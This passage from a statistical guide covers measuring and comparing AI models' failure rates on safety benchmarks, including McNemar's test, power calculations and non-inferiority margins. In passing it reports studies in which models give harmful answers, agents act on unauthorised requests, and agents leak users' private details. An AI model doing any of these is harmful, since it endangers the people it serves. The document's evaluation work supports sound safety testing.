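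Another way to estimate a rare failure rate is to make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it is less likely to refuse, and collect answers from the altered version. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers, estimates how often the original model would answer that prompt harmfully. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

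This method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate concerns one known prompt. Extending the estimates to new prompts requires a further assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes using per-prompt probabilities to forecast behavior in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, on the assumption that users' prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts. Kaur's boundary thus limits what evaluators can learn by counting failures, and other methods can go beyond it if they make other assumptions.

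### What counts as an independent trial

All the bounds above assume *n* independent trials. If 520 prompts consist of 52 groups of ten, and a model always passes or fails a whole group together, then there are only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound after no failures is 5.6% instead of 0.57%. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but any positive correlation among items makes a result with no failures more likely at a given failure rate, and so less informative. Kaur also warns against counting the steps of an attack as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial.

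Several answers to the same prompt aren't independent trials either. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating prompts as trials, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

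Repeated attempts can also expose failures that a single attempt misses. Angell and colleagues gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, and took its most likely answer to each. One of the 313 answers (0.3%) was harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per prompt, 17.9% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer. One harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a prompt to count, so 17.9% is not the share of answers that were harmful. The figure also depends on a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average would report a harmful answer for about 63% of prompts even if the model never gave one.

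For AI agents that work in several steps, the risk from repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a setback. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test in which two Gemini models tried a dangerous task with four stages. Each model made ten attempts at every stage and never succeeded, which was the safe outcome. The paper calculates how many further attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 if every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

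The rule of three also doesn't apply if the developer has trained the model on the benchmark's items. Suppose a model fails three of 500 prompts, and the developer trains it on corrected responses to those three and runs the test again. The model may now pass every prompt, but because it has been fitted to these prompts, the result doesn't put a bound on its failure rate on others.

### Comparing two models near 100%

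An upper bound on one model's failure rate does not show that the model is safer than another. If the new contrast dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare medical treatments can lead to incoherent assessments. The same could happen with AI models. If one model fails none of 100 items and another fails none of 500, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 3.0% and 0.6%, a difference due entirely to the size of the tests.

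If one model fails none of 500 items and another fails ten, the two-point gap is strong evidence of a difference between them. If the two were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either model, so the probability that all ten came from the same model would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for the 500 items per model, gives nearly the same p-value.

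With 100 items per model, a two-point gap could be 0 failures against 2. If the two models were equally likely to fail, both failures would come from the same model about half the time, so this result is uninformative. The upper confidence bound on the first model's failure rate, 3.0%, is higher than the second model's observed rate of 2%.

| Failures | Items per model | Gap | Fisher's exact p-value |
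|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 100 | 2 points | 0.50 |
| 0 and 10 | 500 | 2 points | 0.002 |
| 40 and 50 (models A and B) | 500 | 2 points | 0.32 |

When failures are rare, their number typically varies by chance by about its own square root, which is six or seven for A and B. The number varies much less for a model that almost never fails, so ten extra failures stand out.

If a model fails no items on a benchmark of 100 or more, another model must fail at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the better model fails one item, the other must fail at least eight, and if it fails two, at least ten. Six failures equal six percentage points on 100 items, 1.2 points on 500 and about 0.1 points on the 5,694 items of AIR-Bench 2024.

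When failures are this rare, showing a significant difference between two models takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. If a model passes all 299 items on a test, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes thousands of items per model, according to Kaur's power calculations. Two models can both get perfect scores even when one is ten times as likely to fail as the other. If their true failure rates were 0.1% and 0.01%, both would pass all 500 items on a benchmark about 58% of the time.

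The coin-toss calculation works whether the two models took the same items or separate sets, because a model that fails no items shares no failures with any other. A and B, however, may have failed many of the same items, and the p-value of 0.32 does not account for any such overlap.

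## How can two models be compared on the same items?

The simplest comparison treats A and B as if they had taken separate sets of 500 items. Variances of independent results add, so the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.21² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.81 percentage points.

A's two-point lead is only 1.11 of these standard errors. If the two models had equal true pass rates, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about 27% of the time (the p-value). Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, gave 0.32. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the data are also compatible with a small lead for B.

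This is the unpaired test. As Miller points out, it needs only the two scores and their standard errors, so it works even when two labs used different items. But A and B took the same items, and accounting for that can change the p-value more than a hundredfold.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their pass rates is significant at the 5% level, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, is not a substitute for the test. Suppose B had passed 440 items, or 88%. Its 95% Wilson interval would run from 84.9% to 90.6%, overlapping A's interval of 89.3% to 94.1% by more than a point. But the unpaired test would give a standard error of 1.89 points for the four-point gap and a p-value of 0.035.

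The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error in full. Two Wald intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 5.2 points here. The test requires a gap of 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.7 points. The square root accounts for the fact that the two pass rates are unlikely to have large sampling errors in opposite directions at once.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give two shortcuts that work for unpaired data. If the two models' 95% intervals do not overlap, the p-value for the difference is below 0.05. If one model's interval contains the other's score, the p-value is above 0.05. For charts where readers will judge significance at the 5% level by checking whether intervals overlap, simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* support using 84% intervals.

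Checking whether one model's interval contains the other's score doesn't work when both models are tested on the same items. B's original interval, 87.1 to 92.3%, contains A's 92%, but the difference between them may still be highly significant.

### McNemar's test

Each of the 500 items has one of four outcomes. Here is one set of results that fits the published scores:

| | B passes | B fails |
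|---|---|---|
| A passes | 430 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 20 |

Each model's true pass rate is the probability that both models pass an item plus the probability that only that model does. The first term is the same for both models and cancels when we subtract, so the difference between their rates depends only on discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails. If the models have the same true pass rate, each is equally likely to be the one that passes a discordant item.

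The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Let *b* be the number of items that only A passes, *c* the number that only B passes, and *m* = *b* + *c*. If *b* is larger than *c*, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of *c* or fewer heads in *m* tosses:

2 × [C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *c*)] / 2ᵐ.

When *m* is large, a normal approximation is enough. The number of items that favour A then has a mean of *m*/2 and a standard deviation of √*m*/2, so A's count lies

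*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

standard deviations above the mean.

A's lead is always ten items, but the number of discordant items can vary:

| Only A passes / only B passes | Both pass | Both fail | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 | 430 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 15 / 5 | 445 | 35 | 0.04 |
| 10 / 0 | 450 | 40 | 0.002 |

All three rows have scores of 92% and 90%. With a fair coin, 30 heads in 50 tosses would be unremarkable, 15 in 20 unusual, and 10 in 10 very unlikely. We therefore can't tell from the two pass rates alone whether A's lead is noise. That requires the item-level results, which list the items each model passed.

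The unpaired test treats the two models' failures as unrelated. If they were, A and B would share about 40 × 50/500 = 4 failures, leaving 46 items that only B fails and 36 that only A fails. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.32 for that split, the same as Fisher's test.

### Which version of the test

Like the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact test is conservative because counts are whole numbers. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but was never above 5.4%.

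They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it detected real differences almost as often as the normal approximation. For the 15-to-5 split, it gives a p-value of 0.027, compared with 0.041 from the exact test.

In one of their examples, 65 of 161 myeloma patients were in complete remission before an extra round of treatment and 75 were after it, a gap of ten. Sixteen patients entered remission and six left it. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar borderline case on a public leaderboard. Two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, with p-values of 0.049 from the normal approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. In both cases, the two p-values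 fall on opposite sides of 0.05 but represent about the same strength of evidence.

The choice of test matters more when few items are discordant. If A passes four items that B fails and B passes none that A fails, the p-value is 0.046 with the normal approximation, 0.125 with the exact test and 0.06 with the mid-p test. The normal approximation overstates the evidence here, since four heads in four tosses is not strong evidence against a fair coin. Mid-p is a sensible default, and the exact test suits evaluators who must guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

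McNemar's test also works for one model tested under two conditions, such as with and without a safeguard. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents carry out authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones. It uses the exact version of McNemar's test to compare each model's results with and without information about who is allowed to do what.

### The paired standard error

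A p-value needs an interval beside it to show how large the difference might be. Score each item +1 if only A passes it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is A's lead, and the variance of one score is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance measures how far the two models pass and fail together. For pass/fail results, it is the share of items that both pass minus the product of the two pass rates. With the 15-to-5 split, that is 0.89 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.062, and the variance is

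0.0736 + 0.0900 − 2 × 0.062 = 0.0396.

Dividing the variance by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.89 points, about half the unpaired 1.81. The formula [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n* gives the same variance directly from the counts.

Pairing reduces the standard error whenever the models tend to fail the same items. Miller calls this a "free" reduction, since it requires no extra testing. He recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores for each pair of models. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and with it a reader can work out the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

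√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

### An interval for small counts

Adding and subtracting 1.96 paired standard errors from the difference in pass rates gives a Wald interval, which has the usual weaknesses. If A and B pass the same items, its width is zero. For the four-to-none split, it runs from 0.02 to 1.58 points, which excludes zero even though the models differ on only four items.

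The Bonett–Price interval is an easy repair. As *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) explains, it adds one to each discordant count and then applies the Wald formula. The number of items rises by two, so A and B have 502. The four-to-none interval becomes −0.2 to 1.8 points, which includes zero. If the models pass exactly the same 500 items, the interval is 0.55 points either side of zero. For the two-point gap, the results are:

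| Only A passes / only B passes | Correlation | Paired standard error | 95% Bonett–Price interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 | 0.39 | 1.41 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points |
| 15 / 5 | 0.76 | 0.89 points | 0.2 to 3.8 points |
| 10 / 0 | 0.88 | 0.63 points | 0.7 to 3.3 points |

The adjustment moves these limits by only about a tenth of a point, but it makes more difference on small samples. ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, a guide to a statistics package, compares methods on 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. The rate rose by 28.6 points, with eight discordant results. The lower limit for the increase is 5.2 points with Wald, 2.6 with Toshiro Tango's method and 1.3 with Bonett–Price.

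Tango's interval is the paired counterpart of Wilson's. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* notes that the interval agrees with the corresponding score test. It is a good choice where software offers it. However, according to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango preferred intervals by Robert Newcombe when the difference is small.

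Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with up to 100 items and found that Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference too rarely on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two models' scores.

### When to use a paired bootstrap

A paired bootstrap resamples items, keeping both models' scores on each item together, and calculates A's lead in each new sample. Resampling each model's scores separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

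The method is useful when scores are graded, as with StrongREJECT's scores between 0 and 1, or when the quantity of interest, such as the ratio of two failure rates, has no convenient formula. Kotawala recommends it for graded scores and the formula for pass/fail results. In his simulations with 500 items, the method performed about as well as McNemar's test.

The bootstrap is unreliable with few discordant items. When four items favour A and none favour B, no resample can contain an item that favours B. Only 1.8% of resamples contain none of the four items that favour A, so the 95% interval starts at 0.2 points and excludes zero, as the Wald interval does.

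### When only the totals are published

A reader who knows only that A failed 40 items and B failed 50 can still put bounds on the p-value. The models share *s* failures, where *s* is between 0 and 40, so there are 90 − 2*s* discordant items, which is between 10 and 90. The exact p-value falls from 0.34 with no shared failures to 0.002 with 40. It is below 0.05 only if B failed at least 35 of the 40 items that A failed.

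The totals alone sometimes show whether a gap is significant. A lead of five items or fewer, which is at most one point on a 500-item benchmark, can't be significant on the exact test. Even if the models differ on only five items and all five favor the same model, the p-value is 0.06. If A failed 40 of the 500 items and B failed at least 61, the difference is significant however the failures overlap. If B failed 60, a pass rate of 88%, the difference may not be significant, because the exact p-value is 0.057 when the models have no failures in common.

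Kotawala expresses the same limits as a range of possible correlations, from −0.10 to 0.88 for A and B. This puts the standard error of the difference between 0.63 and 1.90 points. The unpaired standard error, 1.81 points, is close to the maximum because two models that rarely fail can't disagree much more often than they would by chance. A significant unpaired result is therefore fairly safe evidence of a difference. If the unpaired result is not significant, a paired test on the item-level results might still find a difference.

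Correlations between real models vary too much to guess a missing one. Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99. A's lead over B would have a p-value of about 0.14 if their correlation were 0.45, and about 0.02 if it were 0.80.

### What a p-value does not say

The 15-to-5 split has a p-value of 0.04. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the models are equally safe, or a 96% chance that A is safer. People often misread p-values this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a survey with two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Only 12.5% of the statisticians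 and epidemiologists answered both correctly.

The probability that A is safer after a 15-to-5 split depends on the evaluator's prior, although the p-value is 0.04 whatever the prior. Suppose that before the test the evaluator considers every possible share of discordant items favouring A equally likely. The probability that A is safer is then 98.7%. Now suppose that A is B with a new safeguard, and the evaluator gives even odds that the safeguard does nothing. The split had a 1.5% chance of occurring if the safeguard does nothing and a 4.8% chance if it has an effect and every share is again equally likely. That leaves a 24% chance that the safeguard does nothing and only about a 75% chance that A is safer.

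A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. The 30-to-20 and 10-to-0 splits have p-values a hundredfold apart, but A leads by two points in both. In the transplant study, a rise of 28.6 points had an exact p-value of 0.07, while Kotawala's gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.054 because it came from thousands of questions. As Greenland and colleagues advise, readers should judge the size from the confidence interval. Even with the 10-to-0 split, A's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 points.

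## How many items does it take to detect a two-point difference?

Suppose A's true pass rate on new prompts is 92% and B's is 90%. With 500 items, an unpaired test would find a significant difference about 20% of the time. A paired test would find one 29% of the time if the models get different results on 10% of items, and 61% of the time if they do so on only 4%. Reaching the conventional 80% power would take about 400 to 3,500 items, depending on how often the two models fail the same ones.

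### The sample-size formula

Let σ² be the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one item. With *n* items, the standard error of the gap between their average scores is σ/√*n*. In a two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, a gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

Now let the true gap be δ. Observed gaps scatter around δ, and about half of them fall below it. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would therefore detect it only half the time. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, 80% power requires δ to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

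δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√*n*.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ².

The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a one-point difference takes about four times as many items as detecting a two-point difference. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and takes about a third more items.

Miller derives the same formula and applies it to an invented evaluation with graded scores and a variance of 1/9. Detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Detecting a two-point gap under the same assumptions takes about 2,180.

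### Two tables for a two-point gap

If the models take separate sets of items, σ² is the sum of their two variances, *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B). Each model then needs this many items:

| True pass rates | Items per model, unpaired |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,210 |
| 96% and 98% | 1,140 |

A two-point gap is easier to detect when pass rates are near 100%. It is also a bigger difference in safety terms, because a model that passes 98% of items fails half as often as one that passes 96%. Detecting a halved failure rate takes more items as failures become rarer. For a small failure rate *f*, the variance is about 1.5*f* and the gap is *f*/2, so *n* is about 47/*f*. This is roughly 4,700 items per model at a 1% failure rate and 47,000 at 0.1%.

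If both models take the same items, σ² is *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of discordant items:

| Discordant items | Split per 500 items | Items, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15 to 5 | 780 |
| 10% | 30 to 20 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 55 to 45 | 3,920 |

If A and B failed items independently of each other, 16.4% of items would be discordant and the paired requirement would be 3,210 items, the same as the unpaired one. Models with lower scores can disagree on 20% of items, but A and B cannot, because their failure rates add up to only 18%.

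The paired table requires a value for *d*, which nobody knows before the test. A small pilot run gives only a rough estimate. If ten of 100 pilot items are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for *d* runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the corresponding sample size from about 1,080 items to 3,410. Item-level results from earlier versions of the same models are a better guide if the developer kept them.

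These figures use the normal approximation, which slightly overstates the power of the exact version of McNemar's test. Kotawala simulated paired comparisons on 500 items with gaps chosen to give 80% power. Median power was 79% for the normal approximation and the mid-p test, but 76% for the exact test.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Most evaluators use an existing benchmark and can't choose *n*, but they can solve the formula for the minimum detectable difference, 2.80 × σ/√*n*. The table gives this difference in percentage points for 80% power. The unpaired column assumes the better model passes 92% of items.

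| Items | Unpaired | Paired, 4% discordant | Paired, 10% discordant | Paired, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | none | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The "none" is literal: with only about four discordant items, the exact test can't find any gap significant.

Agent benchmarks are often this small because each scenario is a lot of work to build. Siu and colleagues had 45 scenario pairs for each type of attack. They calculate that they could detect a change of 12.4 points if six pairs were discordant, 18.5 points if ten were, and 42.4 points if all 45 were. That was enough for their main result. On one type of attack, telling the agents what the user was allowed to do raised the average share of pairs they handled correctly from 4.9% to 51.8%. A benchmark of that size can reasonably be used to test whether a safeguard works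 at all, but not to rank two good models.

### Power on existing safety benchmarks

Kaur calculated how often each of eight evaluation suites would detect a halving of the failure rate. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so the results differ only because the suites differ in size. Each calculation simulated 8,000 comparisons between two models and applied a one-sided, unpaired test at the 5% level.

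If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench's 520 items give the 22.6% power mentioned earlier. Power is 14.9% with the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 items and 59.3% with the 2,100-item subset of SafetyBench. None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which requires 3,679 items per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. If the failure rate instead falls from 8% to 4%, the required number is about 430 by the formula, and half of the suites have adequate power.

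An unpaired test overstates the number of items needed when both models take the same prompts. But when failures are rare, these benchmarks are too small even for a paired test. In the best case, the better model fails only items that the other model also fails. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with a two-sided test would then take about 1,560 items, three times the size of AdvBench.

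### Close gaps on large leaderboards

Kotawala applied the paired formula to each pair of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. He calculated how many items a test would need to detect the observed gap, assuming it was the true one, and called the pair unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved, with gaps between 0.08 and 0.86 points. On an older leaderboard with smaller tests, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less.

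A gap is significant at 1.96 standard errors but resolved only at 2.80, so a result with a p-value just under 0.05 has only about half the items needed to resolve the gap. As Kotawala acknowledges, the verdict for a single pair adds no information beyond its p-value. The verdict is also unreliable for planning, because an observed gap that is too large by luck makes the required number of items look too small. Someone designing a benchmark should calculate the number of items from the smallest gap that would matter.

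The MMLU-Pro results show how much discordance affects the number of items needed. The models ranked second and third were 1.73 points apart, and 778 items would be enough to detect that gap. The fifth and sixth were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but detecting that gap would take 5,786 items. The first pair's scores had a correlation of 0.93, compared with only 0.45 for the second pair.

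Across the 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was close to the theoretical value of 1/(1 − correlation). Kotawala mistakenly attributes the unpaired formula to Miller. Miller states that his sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, and it subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores. The paired formula therefore saves items compared with an unpaired analysis, but not compared with Miller's method.

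The formula also works on real data. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the size the formula gave from the actual results. The difference was significant under McNemar's test in 80 to 83% of the samples.

### A mistake that halves the answer

Many power calculations measure the gap on a transformed scale,

*h* = 2 arcsin√*p*_A − 2 arcsin√*p*_B,

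because the variance of an estimated pass rate on this scale is about 1/*n* whatever the rate is. Comparing one model with a fixed, known rate takes 7.85/*h*² items. Comparing two models takes twice as many per model, since both rates have sampling error.

Multiplying 7.85/*h*² by (1 − correlation) to allow for pairing is a mistake. Kotawala shows that for close models this gives almost exactly half the correct number of items. With pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028, but this formula gives 515. A test with 515 items would have a power of about 51%.

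A published study of AI agents also seems to omit a factor of two. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether agents with access to a user's calendar, messages and to-do lists disclose private details to the wrong people. They ran 15 agents on 117 scenarios and state that this was enough to detect an 11.7-point difference in leakage rates with 80% power. They name a test for two proportions, but their figure matches the formula for a single proportion. The two-proportion formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 16 points, starting from a leakage rate of 65%. Because all the agents faced the same scenarios, a paired test could detect a smaller difference, which would be 11.7 points if the agents' results had a correlation of about 0.5. The error doesn't threaten the main finding, since the best and worst agents were 84 points apart.

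### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

A test that rarely detects a two-point gap will usually give a nonsignificant result, whether or not the gap exists. With 500 items and 10% discordance, the result would be nonsignificant 71% of the time if A really is two points better, and 95% of the time if the models are equally safe. A nonsignificant result would therefore shift a reader's belief only slightly.

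In one of the tests by Siu and colleagues, the share of scenario pairs that MiniMax M2.7 handled correctly rose by 17.8 points when it received a list of permitted actions. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 33 points, so the result does not show that the list made no difference.

The same reasoning is more tempting when the observed gap is small and the developer would like it to be zero. A developer who halves the number of items is more likely to be able to write "We found no significant loss of safety", because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real loss.

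### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a stated margin, and the developer needs data that reject it. With a two-point margin and a one-sided 5% threshold, the new model passes if the two-sided 90% confidence interval for its shortfall lies entirely below two points. A small benchmark produces a wide interval, which makes the test harder to pass.

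The sample-size formula changes in two ways. The one-sided threshold is 1.645 in place of 1.96, and the margin *m* takes the place of the gap. If the two models are in fact equally safe,

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d*/*m*² ≈ 6.18 × *d*/*m*².

With 10% discordance and a two-point margin, this gives 1,546 paired items. That number depends heavily on the assumption that the two models are equally safe. If the new model is truly one point worse, which is still acceptable under a two-point margin, the true difference is only one point from the margin and the test needs about 6,180 items. If the new model is one point better, about 690 are enough.

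The ordinary test found no significant difference in the 30-to-20 split between A and B. This test uses the 90% interval for A's lead, which runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points. A passes as a replacement for B because it is at most 0.3 points worse, but B fails as a replacement for A because it could be more than four points worse.

Developers of compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to cut running costs, often make claims of this kind. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None declared a numerical margin in advance or came with item-level results for the tasks in question, and five reported too little for anyone to assess the numbers. Readers therefore have no way to check the claims, though Singh does not call any of them false. The audit concerns accuracy, not safety.

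Models with similar scores can also disagree on many items. Singh compressed one model by two different methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 maths problems. Their average scores over five runs of the compression were 0.58 points apart, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. At that rate, the formula gives 2,730 items for a two-point margin. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons from public data, a compressed model scored the same as its original, but in 128 of those the two got different items right.

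Discordance also explains why a harder benchmark does not necessarily need more items. For compressed models, Singh finds a median discordance of 14% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A two-point margin requires 2,164 items on MMLU and 749 on GPQA.

However, Singh describes these as requirements for equivalence, which is a stronger claim than non-inferiority. Equivalence means that the new model is neither worse nor better by more than the margin, so it requires a test in each direction. When the models are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number of items from 1,546 to 2,141 at 10% discordance. With 1,546 items, the chance of passing both is only 60%. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for safety, because it is not a problem if the new model is much safer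 than the old one.

The choice of margin matters as much as the number of items. A two-point margin allows failures to rise by a quarter when the original pass rate is 92% (from 8% to 10%), but to triple when it is 99% (from 1% to 3%). Because a margin that seems small can be far too loose for a model that rarely fails, it is better to set it as a proportion of the failure rate. Losses can also accumulate if a developer compares each release only with the previous one. Five releases could each lose almost two points and still pass, leaving the last one nearly ten points worse than the original.

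### Why small tests exaggerate the gaps they find

Low power also distorts significant results. With 500 items and 10% discordance, a gap has to be at least about 2.8 points to be significant. If A's true lead is two points, every significant result in A's favour overstates that lead.

The table shows what happens when the true gap is two points and 10% of items are discordant, using the normal approximation:

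| Items | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7.6 points |
| 500 | 29% | 3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 81% | 2.2 points |

With 100 items, significant gaps are nearly four times the true size on average, and about one in twenty of them favours the wrong model. The average gap over all tests, significant or not, is still two points. The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant gaps, as happens when developers announce only the improvements that passed the test or readers remember only those.

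This is a reason to discount a striking result from a small benchmark, even when its p-value is low. If a new safeguard appears to cut failures by eight points on 100 prompts, the true effect is probably smaller, particularly if similar safeguards have achieved only a point or two. Rerunning the comparison on new prompts gives an estimate without this bias, provided the developer reports it whatever the outcome. Reusing the same 100 prompts would preserve any luck in their selection.

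Siu and colleagues guard against this by flagging significant changes that are smaller than the minimum detectable difference. Nine of their 136 significant results fall below it. The flag is useful, but an unflagged result can still be inaccurate, because the minimum detectable difference refers to the true gap, and chance can push the observed gap above it.

### What adaptive item selection saves

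Most items on a safety benchmark provide little information about which of two good models is safer, because both models pass them. Adaptive testing is meant to skip these items. It estimates each item's difficulty from earlier models' results, then chooses the next item based on the new model's results so far, favouring items the model is about equally likely to pass or fail.

Adaptive selection can save a great deal of computing and judging. If an evaluator had known in advance which 50 items made up the 30-to-20 split, running only those would have given the same p-value, 0.20, with a tenth of the items. Adaptive selection can reproduce the full benchmark's result with fewer items, but it can't make the 500 items more representative of the population of prompts.

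To gain precision, the evaluator needs a larger pool of prompts to select from. Suppose the two models always get the same result on half of the prompts, and the evaluator can recognise those prompts. Among the remaining prompts, a two-point gap becomes a four-point gap and 10% discordance becomes 20%. Detecting the gap then takes about 970 test items instead of 1,950, but the evaluator still needs a pool of 1,950 to choose them from. This is practical with a benchmark as large as AIR-Bench 2024 but doesn't help with one that has 500 items.

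Adaptive selection also has drawbacks. The raw pass rate on the chosen items no longer estimates the pass rate on the benchmark, because the chosen items are harder than average, so the evaluator needs a statistical model to convert one into the other. If two models receive different items, the comparison loses some of the benefit of pairing. Many adaptive tests also stop as soon as the result looks clear, which produces too many false positives at the usual threshold. Kotawala finds that using a threshold that stays valid however often the evaluator checks roughly doubles the number of items required.

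For safety testing, the most serious weakness is that the difficulty estimates come from older models. An item that every earlier model passed looks uninformative, so an adaptive test tends to skip it. If a new training method makes a model fail on that kind of prompt, the adaptive test could miss a failure that the full benchmark would show.

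## What happens when benchmark items resemble one another?

Suppose the 500 items given to A and B came from 50 templates, each filled in ten different ways. If a model's results on the ten versions of a template are moderately correlated, the 500 items provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin of error on A's 92% pass rate grows from 2.4 points to 4.6.

Items that share a source form what statisticians call a cluster. The source can be a template, a scenario, a passage of text or an original prompt that someone has reworded or translated.

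### How safety benchmarks acquire clusters

Good test prompts are slow to write, so developers often make several items from one idea. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) expands 110 harmful tasks for AI agents into 440. Each task has a detailed version and an open-ended one with fewer details, each with and without a hint about which tool to use first. An agent that refuses to order a fake passport in one version will probably refuse in the other three.

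*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts about protein design in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group describe the same task but differ in how dangerous the protein is.

XSTest's prompts are clustered in two ways. The safe prompts fall into ten types, with 25 prompts in each. There are also pairs of similar prompts, because Röttger and colleagues made the unsafe prompts by minimally editing safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "kill" fails the safe prompt and passes the unsafe one. Results on such a pair can therefore be negatively correlated, which would make a combined score more precise than the binomial formula implies.

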